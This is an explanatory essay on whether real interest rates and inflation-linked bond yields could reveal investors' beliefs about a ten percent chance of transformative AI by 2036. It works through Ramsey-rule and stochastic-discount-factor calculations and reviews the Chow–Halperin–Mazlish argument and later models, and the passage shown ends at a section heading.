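# Whether real interest rates can distinguish a ten percent chance of transformative AI

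## How real interest rates became evidence about AI timelines

A real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting expected inflation. If a bank pays 5 percent on a one-year deposit and the depositor expects prices to rise by 3 percent, she expects to be able to buy about 2 percent more at the end of the year. Economists have long connected real rates with expectations about growth. In the textbook account, people who expect to be much richer later save less now, so borrowers have to pay more for the savings that remain. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this account to artificial intelligence in an online essay, *AGI and the EMH*. They argued that investors who expected AI to transform the world soon would drive long-term real interest rates far above their actual level, whether they expected AI to enrich humanity or to exterminate it. Since rates were low, investors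 apparently expected neither outcome soon.

### Bonds, yields and basis points

An ordinary bond pays fixed sums of money, so its interest rate combines the real rate with a guess about future inflation. Inflation-linked bonds remove the need for that guess by adjusting their payments for inflation. The U.S. government first issued its version, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), in 1997. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, they run for 5, 10 or 30 years and pay a fixed interest rate on a principal that rises and falls with inflation. On a $1,000 bond with a rate of 2 percent, a 3 percent rise in prices lifts the principal to $1,030 and a year's interest from $20 to about $20.60. At maturity the holder receives the adjusted principal or the original one, whichever is larger. The bond's yield, meaning the annual return to someone who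 buys it at today's market price and holds it to maturity, is therefore an imperfect market measure of the real interest rate.

Suppose a bond makes a single payment, ten years from now, of whatever sum will then buy what $100 buys today. If it sells for $82.03, the buyer earns 2 percent a year, because 82.03 × 1.02¹⁰ = 100. This annual return is the bond's zero-coupon yield. If investors start to want 2.5 percent, a rise of 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the price must fall to $78.12, because the payment stays the same. Yields and prices move in opposite directions, so anyone who expects yields to rise can make money by betting against bonds.

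Add a second bond of the same kind that pays in twenty years and yields 2.5 percent, so that it sells for $61.03. The two prices together imply a rate for the second decade alone. It is the rate x at which 1.02¹⁰ × (1 + x)¹⁰ = 1.025²⁰, and it comes to about 3 percent. Economists call this a forward rate. Forward rates matter for beliefs about AI because an investor who expects a transformation in the 2040s has no particular reason to want a higher return for the years before it, and a 20-year yield averages the two stretches together. (TIPS pay interest twice a year, so analysts have to estimate zero-coupon yields and forward rates from the prices of many bonds at once.)

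### Rich or dead

Chow and colleagues use an example to show why a risk of extinction would raise real interest rates. A woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. At a real interest rate of zero, she would want to borrow $10, because she would have to repay it only if she were alive, so she would repay $5 on average. She would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100 percent, when she would have a 50 percent chance of repaying $20, or $10 on average. If everyone shared her belief, nobody would lend at a lower rate.

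The prospect of great wealth raises interest rates in a similar way. Someone who is sure that her income will double next year knows that an extra dollar will mean less to her then than it does today. Economists call the value of one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and they use γ, or risk aversion, to measure how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With γ = 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, so she will lend only at a rate of at least 100 percent, the same rate she would require if she instead faced a 50 percent chance of extinction.

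The general formula is the Ramsey rule. A saver gives up some marginal utility today and gets back 1 + r units of consumption next year, which she values at next year's marginal utility, marked down for impatience and for the chance that she will not be there. She stops adjusting her savings when the loss and the gain match. If growth is certain, that happens, to a close approximation, at

r = ρ + γg

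where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the risk of death) and g is the growth rate of consumption.

Chow and colleagues take γ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent as their benchmark. Growth of 2 percent a year then gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. They chose 30 percent because the AI forecaster Tom Davidson had used it to define "explosive growth", a tenfold acceleration comparable to that of the industrial revolution. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than three years. Real rates in their data, which go back to the 1980s for Britain and the 1990s for the United States, Canada and Australia, never rose above 5 percent.

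The 31 percent is only a rough estimate because it depends on γ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023), an academic version of the essay, reports that economists usually pick values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5. With 30 percent growth, the same formula then gives a real rate between 16 and 151 percent. Every rate in that range is far outside experience, so the choice of γ hardly matters if investors are certain that such growth is coming. It matters much more if they give it only a modest probability.

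### The January 2023 argument

The essay appeared on 10 January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who worry about AI risk. Some of them expected transformative AI within ten or twenty years. The term means AI that changes the human trajectory as much as the industrial revolution did. The academic version distinguishes "aligned" AI, which acts in line with human values and raises world growth above 30 percent a year, from "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction.

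Chow and colleagues compared these expectations with the prices of the longest bonds they could find. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent and had been below zero as recently as March of that year. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real rate of minus 2.4 percent. Austria had a 100-year bond yielding less than 3 percent before inflation. The reasoning is that people who lend for fifty years at a negative real rate cannot be expecting to be dead or extremely rich for most of that time.

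From this they concluded that markets were "decisively" rejecting timelines of 0 to 10 years and, less firmly, that markets did not seem to place high odds on transformative AI even 30 to 50 years out. They based the first conclusion on two test cases, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2032, which in their model added 13 and 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year real rate.

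On this argument, real interest rates are easier to interpret than share prices because they should rise whether investors expect AI to bring a boom or a catastrophe, so a low rate is evidence against both forecasts. A chipmaker's shares might soar if investors expect a boom, but the shares would be worthless to them if AI killed them, so a high or low price could reflect many combinations of the two expectations. Even if investors expect only a boom, the effect on share prices is ambiguous, because the growth that raises future profits also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

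Readers could then conclude either that timelines are long or that investors are wrong. The first conclusion relies on the efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of the title), which holds that prices already contain all public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. Chow and colleagues found this a reasonable starting point. If investors are wrong, whoever is right could make a lot of money. Chow and colleagues roughly estimated the sums involved for American government bonds. Investors held about $17 trillion of them, and the average bond would lose about 4 percent of its value for each percentage point that yields rose. A rise of three points would therefore wipe out 12 percent, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for slightly more than half of the sensitivity, or about $1 trillion of the loss.

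They cautioned that this trade is risky. Yields might fall before they rise, and a speculator could run out of money in the meantime. Unaligned AI might also arrive so suddenly that the market never corrects and nobody profits. They also suggested that people who believe in short timelines could borrow now, at a rate they consider too low, and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety research. This would work even if the market never corrected.

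Besides long timelines and inefficient markets, there is a third possibility, which is that investors might assign a substantial probability to transformative AI while the formula is wrong about how that belief affects bond prices. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Anyone who compares an actual price with a "correct" one is testing market efficiency and a pricing model together, so a mismatch does not show which of the two is wrong. Both could also be wrong when the prices match. Chow and colleagues presented their argument as the best existing outside-view evidence on timelines, meaning evidence that needs no detailed theory of how AI will develop, but also as one model among several that a forecaster should consider. By November 2023, the academic version made the more modest claim that monitoring real interest rates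 is a "promising framework" for forecasting AI timelines.

### What others did with it

The economist Tyler Cowen soon shared the argument with readers of his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* A later post there, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), summarised it again and objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

Interest rates were also cited in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put the chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 at 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated this by multiplying ten conditional probabilities, including 60 percent for inventing the necessary algorithms, 16 percent for running them at under $25 an hour, and 70 percent for avoiding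 derailment by war. The calculation doesn't use interest rates, but an appendix cites low rates as corroboration. It calls a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with such AI arriving within 20 years. That claim is too strong, because under the Ramsey rule a one-year rate depends on expected growth and the risk of death over the coming year, so it is almost no evidence about 2040. The 30-year rate of 1.6 percent, which they also cite, is more relevant. They consider market prices only "weak" evidence about AI, however, because financial markets predicted the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones so poorly.

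Since then, finance academics and central bankers have taken up the question. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond yields move when AI companies release new models. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, cite the argument of Chow and colleagues while asking why real rates have risen since 2020. They also describe a disagreement inside the Federal Reserve about whether AI pushes real rates up or down. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase firms' demand for capital and reduce household saving, which would raise the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, who has also served as a governor, hold that AI lowers production costs and so lets the central bank keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. These officials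 are discussing a familiar kind of productivity boom, with growth far below 30 percent, but their disagreement about the direction of the effect still makes it somewhat harder to infer beliefs about AI from interest rates.

### Ten percent by the end of 2036

The 31 percent benchmark assumes investors are certain of explosive growth, and the "decisive" rejection concerns investors who give it even odds within five or ten years. Many people who take transformative AI seriously give it a much lower probability, such as ten percent by the end of 2036. Rejecting those stronger beliefs does not settle whether investors hold this weaker one. In the essay's model, a ten percent chance by 2043 adds only half a percentage point to the 30-year real rate. That rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

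Halperin now takes a similar view of what interest rates can show. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this rules out a confident expectation of 30 percent growth soon, but that 5 percent growth, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

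Nobody can observe the baseline rate, the one that would prevail if investors gave transformative AI no chance. Suppose a ten percent chance raises real rates by half a percentage point. A real rate of 2.75 percent could then reflect a baseline of 2.25 percent and investors who believe in that chance, or a baseline of 2.75 percent and investors who give transformative AI no chance. The question is therefore how large the effect of a ten percent chance should be, and whether anyone could distinguish it from everything else that moves real rates.

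The ten percent figure is disputed, with published forecasts on both sides of it. In the March 2026 interview, Halperin said people in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that another industrial revolution is coming soon. He himself found a boom like that of the late 1990s plausible in the next few years and explosive growth possible perhaps twenty years out. Neither view came with a probability, so the numbers here come from 2022 and 2023. The judges of the Open Philanthropy contest then gave chances from about 10 to about 45 percent for AI that does nearly all valuable work cheaply by 2043, and the FTX Future Fund, another grantmaker, had a median of 20 percent. Chow and colleagues spread such forecasts over the years by setting the annual chance at 1.5 times its initial level after 2030 and twice its initial level after 2036. If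 nothing arrives before 2027, a forecast of 10 percent by 2043 then implies a little under 5 percent by the end of 2036, 20 percent implies a little under 10, and 45 percent implies a little under 25. These forecasts predate three years of rapid progress in AI, and cheap machine labour is not quite the same as 30 percent growth, so they show the width of the disagreement better than they show current opinion. But even in 2023, bond prices could not have settled most of that disagreement if they could not distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent one.

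## How far a ten percent chance should move real rates

Suppose an investor buys a ten-year bond at the end of 2026, to match a forecast that runs to the end of 2036. The bond makes a single inflation-protected payment when it matures. In the standard model, a ten percent chance of human extinction before then raises the yield by about 105 basis points. A ten percent chance of 30 percent growth raises it by about 70 basis points if γ is 1. Multiplying the ten percent chance by 28 points of extra growth would give 280 basis points, which is much larger than either figure.

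### The price of a payment in 2036

The bond's price is an average, over everything that might happen by 2036, of how much investors would value the payment. In symbols,

P = E[M]

where E is the probability-weighted average and M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put today on a payment in a given future state. The simplest model has one representative person, whose consumption C follows that of the whole economy. For her,

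M = exp(−10ρ) × (C₂₀₃₆ / C₂₀₂₆)^(−γ)

if she is alive in 2036, and M = 0 if she is not. (As before, γ is risk aversion. Here ρ covers impatience and the ordinary risk of death, because extinction by AI enters separately.) Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the same equation. It suits bonds well because a bond pays the same amount in every state, so its price depends only on M.

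Continuous compounding is the easiest way to turn a price into a yield. A sum earning a rate r for ten years grows by a factor of exp(10r), so a price P implies a yield of y = −ln(P)/10. Without AI, and with steady growth of 2 percent, the yield is y₀ = ρ + 0.02γ, which is the Ramsey rule again.

The calculation also takes the path of consumption as given, a simplification Chow and colleagues also make. If people who expected to be richer could invest less and consume more today, their marginal utility today would fall, and interest rates would rise by less.

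### If money becomes useless

Let p be the probability that, before the bond pays, something happens after which another unit of consumption is worth nothing to anybody. Extinction is the obvious case. Unlimited abundance is another, since a person who already has everything she wants gains nothing from one more unit. M is zero in both. If the world otherwise carries on as it would have without AI, the price is

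P = (1 − p) × P₀

where P₀ is the price without AI. The yield is therefore

y = y₀ − ln(1 − p)/10

For p = 10 percent, −ln(0.9) is 0.1054, and a tenth of that is 0.0105, or 105 basis points. A 5 percent chance adds 51 basis points and a 15 percent chance adds 163. Near 10 percent, each further percentage point of probability adds about 11 basis points. These numbers don't depend on the baseline rate y₀, or on risk aversion γ, because a useless payment is worth nothing at any level of risk aversion.

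The bond that promises $100 in ten years and costs $82.03 at a yield of 2 percent is a convenient check. With a ten percent chance that the payment will be useless, a buyer should offer 10 percent less, or $73.83. At that price the bond yields 3.08 percent a year. (The rise is 108 basis points here, slightly more than 105, because 2 and 3.08 percent are ordinary annual rates.)

Andrews and Farboodi show that extinction and utopia have the same effect on a bond's price in the model. They allow for a random date after which asset holdings no longer affect anyone's welfare, and the price depends only on when that date might come. How good or bad life is afterwards does not enter the formula, because holding a bond cannot change it.

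Andrews and Farboodi also had to relax the common assumption in finance theory that M is always above zero. They require only that M is never negative. The usual argument for the assumption is that if M were zero in some state, an investor could get a claim that pays only in that state for free, and everyone would want as much of it as possible. That argument fails after extinction, when nobody is left to want the claim, and in an economy of unlimited abundance, where nobody needs it.

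This version of the theory also makes it harder to find a better instrument than bonds. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of extinction, every claim that pays in 2036, whether a bond payment or a dividend, loses the same fraction of its value, so the ratio between two such prices doesn't change. An analyst who wants to detect fear of extinction therefore has to compare payments at different dates, as a yield does.

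### Why 105 basis points is the maximum

Extinction gives the largest effect that a ten percent chance can have in this model. A payment cannot be worth less than nothing to an investor, so a ten percent chance cannot lower the price by more than ten percent. This limit holds even if the government would default after the event, because a missed payment is worth no less than one that nobody can use. If people instead survive and become rich, a payment still has some value to them, so the price falls by less than ten percent and the yield rises by less than 105 basis points. If AI made bondholders poorer, the price could rise.

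The maximum holds only if the other 90 percent of possible futures look as they would have without AI. Suppose investors also expect AI to raise ordinary growth in those futures from 2 to 3 percent. With γ = 1, this adds another 100 basis points, almost as much as a ten percent chance of extinction. A bond yield does not distinguish this expectation of a good but familiar kind of boom from a belief in transformative AI.

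The formula can also be used to infer a probability from a change in yields. If beliefs about AI raised the ten-year real yield by 100 basis points, and the other futures were unchanged, investors must have assigned the event a probability of at least 9.5 percent, since 1 − exp(−0.1) = 0.095. They might have assigned it a much higher probability if they expected riches instead of extinction.

### If growth jumps to 30 percent

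If transformative AI causes a growth boom, its arrival date matters, because people would be far richer by 2036 if the boom began in 2028 than if it began in 2035. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate λ, meaning the same chance each year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. A ten percent chance over ten years requires exp(−10λ) = 0.9, so λ is 1.05 percent a year.

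On arrival, growth jumps from 2 to 30 percent and stays there. (Both are continuous rates. A continuous 30 percent is about 35 percent by the ordinary annual measure.) If transformative AI arrives s years from now, the economy has 10 − s years of extra growth, at 28 points a year, before the bond pays. The payment then gets exp(−0.28γ(10 − s)) of the weight it would have had without AI. The average over all arrival dates, together with the 90 percent chance of no arrival, gives

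P/P₀ = exp(−10λ) + ∫₀¹⁰ λ exp(−λs) exp(−0.28γ(10 − s)) ds

and the integral works out so that

P/P₀ = exp(−10λ) + λ × [exp(−10λ) − exp(−2.8γ)] / (0.28γ − λ)

For γ = 1, the first term is 0.9. In the second, exp(−2.8) is 0.0608 and λ/(0.28 − λ) is 0.0391, so the term is 0.0391 × (0.9 − 0.0608) = 0.0328. The price is therefore 0.9328 of what it would be without AI, and the real rate rises by −ln(0.9328)/10 = 0.0070, or 70 basis points. For γ = 2, the second term falls to 0.0172 and the rate rises by 86 basis points.

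The second term is the value that investors still attach to the payment in futures with transformative AI. It is zero in the extinction case. In the growth case it is small but still cuts the effect by a third, mainly because of futures in which the AI arrives in the last few years before 2036.

| Rise in the ten-year real yield, in basis points | 5% chance by end of 2036 | 10% chance | 15% chance |
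|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unlimited abundance | 51 | 105 | 163 |
| Growth of 30%, γ = 2 | 42 | 86 | 133 |
| Growth of 30%, γ = 1 | 34 | 70 | 107 |
| Growth of 10%, γ = 1 | 16 | 32 | 49 |

The last row uses the same formula with 8 points of extra growth instead of 28. Growth of 10 percent would be a sharp break with history, but ten years of it would leave people only a little more than twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. An extra payment would still be valuable to them, so a ten percent chance of such a boom adds only 32 basis points.

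The size of the effect on real rates depends on how rich people expect to become as well as on how likely they think it is. This helps explain Halperin's remark that 5 percent growth would be hard to infer from interest rates. An analyst who sees only a rise of 100 basis points cannot tell whether it reflects a perceived 9.5 percent chance of extinction, a 14 percent chance of 30 percent growth or a 29 percent chance of 10 percent growth (with γ = 1 in the two growth cases).

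The choice of γ matters proportionally less than it does when growth is certain. For a ten percent chance of 30 percent growth, the usual range of γ, from 0.5 to 5, implies a rise in real rates of between 48 and 98 basis points, because no value of γ can push the rise above 105.

Other reasonable changes to the assumptions have smaller effects. If the rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent is measured in ordinary annual rates, the figure for γ = 1 falls from 70 to 65. If 15 percent of the futures with transformative AI end in extinction and the rest have 30 percent growth, it rises from 70 to 75.

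### Why the answer is not 280

With γ = 1, a ten percent chance of 28 extra points of growth should raise the real rate by about 70 basis points. Applying the Ramsey rule to expected growth, which rises by 2.8 points, gives an increase of 280 basis points. That is four times too high, for two reasons.

One is timing, because the short cut assumes that the boom, if it comes, starts immediately. With a constant hazard, the boom lasts only about half a year on average before the end of 2036, counting the 90 percent of futures that have none. Multiplying 28 points by this average and spreading the result over ten years gives 142 basis points.

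The rest of the error comes from averaging growth when investors care about marginal utility. To see this alone, suppose the boom would start at once, so that there is a ten percent chance of ten full years of fast growth. By 2036 people in that future would be exp(2.8), or about 16, times as rich as without AI, and an extra unit of consumption would be worth about a sixteenth as much to them. The price would be

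P/P₀ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0608 = 0.9061

and the yield would rise by 99 basis points. Making the boom still bigger would hardly change this. Growth of 300 percent would raise expected growth by almost 30 points, but the yield could still rise by no more than 105 basis points, because the boom was already so large that a payment in it was nearly worthless.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge this in the essay, noting that under uncertainty the real rate reflects expected growth only after each possible future has been reweighted by its marginal utility. Investors mostly buy bonds for the futures in which they will need the money, so a boom counts for less than its probability. In the example just given, the boom has a ten percent probability but contributes only 0.0061 of the total weight of 0.9061, so the bond is priced as if that probability were 0.7 percent.

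A better-known correction for uncertainty gives the wrong answer here too. If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if consumption is lognormally distributed), the real rate is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × variance

The last term lowers the rate because people who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution. For the same gamble over ten years, with γ = 1, average extra growth adds 0.28 to the ten-year return. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2.8², or 0.706, and the last term subtracts half of that, 0.353. Together, the two effects lower the annual rate by 73 basis points.

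That cannot be right, because news that makes people richer in at least one possible future and poorer in none has to raise the real rate, as Chow and colleagues point out in the academic version. The bell-curve formula goes wrong because it assumes that very bad surprises are as likely as very good ones, while a chance of transformative growth adds only a good surprise. So we have to work out the full average, as in the calculation that gave 99.

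### Early or late, short or long

Chow and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not depend on how abruptly AI takes off, provided that consumption ends up high within the period the bond covers. That condition matters a lot for a ten-year bond if AI arrives in the 2030s. Suppose there is a ten percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent on one known date, with γ = 1. The ten-year yield rises by 96 basis points if the date is the end of 2027, 78 if it is the end of 2031, and 25 if it is the end of 2035. If the ten percent chance is instead spread evenly over 2036, the last year before the payment, the yield rises by only 13 basis points, because people would have too little time to become rich before the bond paid. A ten percent chance of extinction raises the yield by 105 basis points whether extinction comes in 2027 or in the last week of 2036, because the payment would be useless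 either way.

Longer bonds cover the years in which a late boom would make people rich, but how far a ten percent chance by the end of 2036 should move their yields also depends on what investors expect after that. If the hazard stays at 1.05 percent a year, the chance of transformative AI reaches 27 percent by the end of 2056, and in the extinction case a 30-year yield rises by the same 105 basis points as a ten-year yield. If investors think that AI will either transform the world by the end of 2036 or not do so at all, the price of a 30-year bond still falls by 10 percent, but the loss is spread over three times as many years, so the yield rises by only 35 basis points.

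With 30 percent growth and γ = 1, the corresponding figures for the 30-year yield are 93 and 35. They are close to the extinction figures because a boom that started by the end of 2036 would have lasted at least twenty years by the time the bond paid, and the payment would be worth almost nothing.

Suppose instead that investors see no chance of transformative AI before 2031 and a ten percent chance in the six years from 2031 to 2036. The hazard in those years is 0.1054/6, or 1.76 percent a year. In the extinction case, forward rates for those years rise by the same amount, about 1.8 percentage points, while forward rates for earlier and later years don't change. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model, too, an annual chance δ of the event adds −ln(1 − δ) to the forward rate, whatever the value of γ.

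Forward rates rise less sharply in the growth case, by an average of only 89 basis points for 2031 to 2036. The increase builds over the period and reaches about 136 basis points in 2036, since people need time to get rich. Forward rates also stay higher for some years after 2036, because a boom that had already started would continue to enrich people.

| Rise in basis points for a 10% chance by end of 2036 | Extinction: steady hazard, continues after 2036 | Extinction: steady hazard, ends in 2036 | Extinction: 2031–2036 only | 30% growth: steady hazard, continues after 2036 | 30% growth: steady hazard, ends in 2036 | 30% growth: 2031–2036 only |
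|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year yield | 105 | 105 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10-year yield | 105 | 105 | 105 | 70 | 70 | 54 |
| 20-year yield | 105 | 53 | 53 | 86 | 52 | 51 |
| 30-year yield | 105 | 35 | 35 | 93 | 35 | 35 |
| Average forward rate, 2031–2036 | 105 | 105 | 176 | 88 | 88 | 89 |

*The growth columns use γ = 1.*

A one-year rate, such as the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited, is a poor guide to a boom even if the hazard starts immediately, because a year of fast growth makes little difference to the value of a payment.

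The forward rate for 2031 to 2036 looks most useful for testing whether investors expect extinction specifically in that period, because it concentrates the effect there. If investors expect growth, however, it can't distinguish a chance spread evenly over the decade from one concentrated late in it, since the bottom row shows 88 and 89 basis points for the two cases. The ten-year yield separates them better, at 70 and 54 basis points, but a slightly different probability could just as easily explain that 16 basis point difference.

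### The model with Cotra's probabilities

In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues built a fuller model of the same kind to calculate what the 30-year real rate should be if investors shared the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster. Cotra had estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when computers could match it. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 report and 2040 in her 2022 update.

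Chow and colleagues smoothed her forecast into an annual chance of 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. The cumulative chance passes one half in 2045, somewhat later than her median. They set the chance that transformative AI would be unaligned at 15 percent, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund. They assumed that growth would jump to 30 percent a year if transformative AI is aligned and stay at 1.8 percent if none arrives. They kept their benchmark values for γ and impatience.

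With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent at every maturity. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9 percent, about three percentage points higher.

The share of unaligned AI makes little difference. As it goes from zero to 100 percent, the 30-year rate rises from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The upper figure follows from the formula for extinction. If the 2 percent and 3 percent chances each apply for seven years and the 4 percent chance for sixteen, the chance that nothing arrives in thirty years is

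0.98⁷ × 0.97⁷ × 0.96¹⁶ = 0.365

The bond is therefore worth 36.5 percent of what it would be worth without AI. Over thirty years, this multiplies the gross annual return by 0.365^(−1/30), or 1.034, which raises the rate from 2.8 percent to 6.3 percent (1.028 × 1.034 = 1.063). Replacing all the extinctions with booms lowers the rate by just half a percentage point, because most booms would start early enough to make the payment nearly worthless anyway. Only those that start in the last few years before the payment date would leave it with much value.

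People who disagree about whether AI will be a blessing or a catastrophe should therefore still roughly agree on the 30-year rate. They should agree less on the ten-year rate, where a ten percent chance adds 105 basis points in one case and 70 in the other.

Chow and colleagues then scaled the annual chances up or down to make the timelines shorter or longer. Cotra's probabilities give a 45 percent chance by 2043. A 20 percent chance by 2043, which implies a little under ten percent by the end of 2036, adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate.

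The 1.1 points are slightly above the 0.93 to 1.05 points that a steady hazard gives for a 30-year bond, mainly because Chow and colleagues let the hazard rise over time. Their hazard averages about 1.25 percent a year over the thirty years, compared with 1.05 percent in the steady case.

The rising hazard also means that most of the effect comes from 2037 onwards. With Cotra's probabilities, the years from 2037 to 2052 account for about 65 percent of the total hazard. If investors assigned the same chances through the end of 2036 and none afterwards, the 30-year rate would move by at most 1.2 points instead of three. So even if we could read the 30-year rate clearly, we would learn more about the 2040s than about the next ten years.

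The same pattern holds in the even-odds cases that led Chow and colleagues to speak of a "decisive" rejection. The extinction formula gives a maximum rise in the annual rate of 15.3 points for a 50 percent chance within five years and 7.4 points for a 50 percent chance within ten, if the same yearly chance continues afterwards. Chow and colleagues' model, in which most of the futures with AI are booms, gives 13.0 and 6.5 points. These effects are large because the hazards are large, at about 14 and 7 percent a year. A ten percent chance over a decade implies a hazard of about one percent a year, and no choice of growth rate or risk aversion can make its effect that large.

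Chow and colleagues also considered the possibility that the economy stops growing. A 20 percent chance of such stagnation by 2053, which they consider too high, reduces the effect of Cotra's timelines from about three percentage points to 2.1. This reduction is large for a modest chance of a fairly undramatic event, again because bond prices weight outcomes by marginal utility. People in a stagnant economy would be poorer than expected and would value the bond's payment more than people made rich by AI would, so stagnation gets more weight in the bond's price.

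None of these results gives a real rate that an analyst could compare directly with the market rate. Without AI, the model's rate was 2.8 percent when the actual 30-year rate was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues attributed the gap to the model's simplicity and noted that adding precautionary saving, for example, would lower the model's rate. They therefore relied on the three-point difference between the two versions of the model, and concluded that markets were not expecting timelines as short as Cotra's. That conclusion is plausible for a three-point effect, but a 1.2-point error in the level is larger than the whole effect of a 20 percent chance by 2043.

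Later versions of the work emphasize these numbers less. The November 2023 academic version omits the model with Cotra's probabilities from its main text. It keeps the Ramsey rule and the 31 percent benchmark, shows that growth and the risk of death raise real rates in a wider family of models, and adds regressions of real rates on growth forecasts. The abstract of a December 2024 version, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), also presents the theory and the cross-country data as the main results. Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version for the same two effects on interest rates, for the tendency of greater uncertainty about consumption to lower rates, and for evidence that medium-term real rates rise with expected growth.

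## Models in which the same chance moves rates by other amounts, or down

The rises of 105 and 70 basis points come from a model in which everyone is alike, consumption today doesn't respond to the news, richer people always value an extra unit of consumption less, and the government always pays its debts. Economists have since dropped each of these assumptions. In some of the resulting models, a chance of transformative AI raises real rates by much more, and in others it lowers them.

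### More investment

If consumption today can change, AI can raise interest rates before it makes anybody richer. A firm that expects a new data centre to be very profitable wants to build it now and has to borrow the money. Somebody must consume less today to free the resources. This raises her marginal utility today, so she requires a higher interest rate to lend. Andrews and Farboodi trace this argument to the textbook theory of investment, in which good news about productivity raises the return firms expect on new capital.

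AI borrowing may already be raising long-term interest rates. Meta, Oracle and other technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets in 2026 by early June, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). In May, 30-year Treasury yields rose to their highest level since 2007, which analysts blamed partly on AI investment and partly on inflation fears and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) argues that when companies finance data centres with long-term bonds, investors want a higher yield to absorb the extra long-term debt.

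None of these sources estimates how much a ten percent chance of transformative AI would raise real interest rates through investment, and the effect could even be to lower them. A data centre is hard to undo, so a firm that expects to learn more about AI soon may wait to build one, which reduces the demand for loans. Firms may also borrow heavily without expecting transformative AI, since ordinary profits can justify a data centre.

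### A race to own the machines

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) has the largest increases. In its model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns that day relative to other households. The parameter λ sets how strongly wealth affects this share. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model reduces to that of Chow and colleagues without extinction. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more of the AI labour.

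Maresca sets γ = 1, assumes that growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent, and tries two sets of timelines. One is fitted to Cotra's forecasts and the other to forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform.

| Interest rate in the first year | Cotra, no race (λ = 0) | Cotra, race (λ = 1) | Metaculus, no race (λ = 0) | Metaculus, race (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 3.07% | 16.34% |
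| 30-year | 7.21% | 12.22% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

The one-year rate barely moves without the race, as in the standard model, but more than triples with it. Making wealth matter still more, by raising λ from 2 to 4, adds less than one percentage point to that rate under either set of timelines.

The bond rate is high in this model even though households race to save, which one would expect to lower interest rates. Households save around 80 percent of output at first, and the return that capital earns in production falls as they accumulate more of it. But bonds don't count when the AI labour is divided up, so if they paid the same return as capital, every household would want to borrow to buy capital and nobody would lend. The bond rate therefore has to exceed the return on capital by enough to compensate a lender for the AI labour she gives up. The general rule for bond prices also implies a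 high rate, because people living on a fifth of output value an extra unit today so highly that they will lend it only for a large repayment next year.

Every household saves the same amount, so each gets the same share it would have had without the race but has consumed less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

He concedes that saving rates of 80 percent are extreme and that real-world frictions would moderate them. The result depends even more on the rule for dividing the AI labour. If the shares depended on total wealth, including bonds, a bond would carry the same advantage as capital, the gap between the two returns would close, and the bond rate would fall along with the return on capital. Whether the bond rate rises or falls therefore depends on whether a Treasury bond helps its owner get a share of the AI economy.

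The figures of 10 and 16 percent are also based on much shorter timelines than a ten percent chance by the end of 2036. In Maresca's formula, the premium on one-year bonds is proportional to the chance that AI arrives in the coming year, other things being equal. A steady chance of about 1 percent a year should therefore produce a much smaller premium.

### Rich savers

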